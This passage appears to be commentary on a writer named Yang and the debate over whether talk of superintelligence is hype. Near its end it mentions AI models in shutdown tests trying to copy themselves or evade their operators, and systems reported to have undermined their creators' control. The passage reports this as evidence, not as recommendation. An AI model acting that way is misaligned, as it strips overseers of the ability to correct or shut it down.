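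Yang agrees that media stories about superintelligence can do harm, but he thinks that dwelling on them distracts people from the ontological significance of superintelligence. This doesn't answer the critics, who can say that a fictional machine has no ontological significance beyond that of its story. He could answer them better by pointing to scientists who have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and Bengio works at a university and a non-profit institute. Their warnings could be wrong, but they are hard to explain as marketing.

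The critics would do better to argue about specific claims. If talk of superintelligence is empty, AI systems should stop improving well short of human experts, and models in shutdown tests should not try to copy themselves or evade their operators. Researchers can test both predictions, and the scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 had already cited systems that undermined their creators' control.
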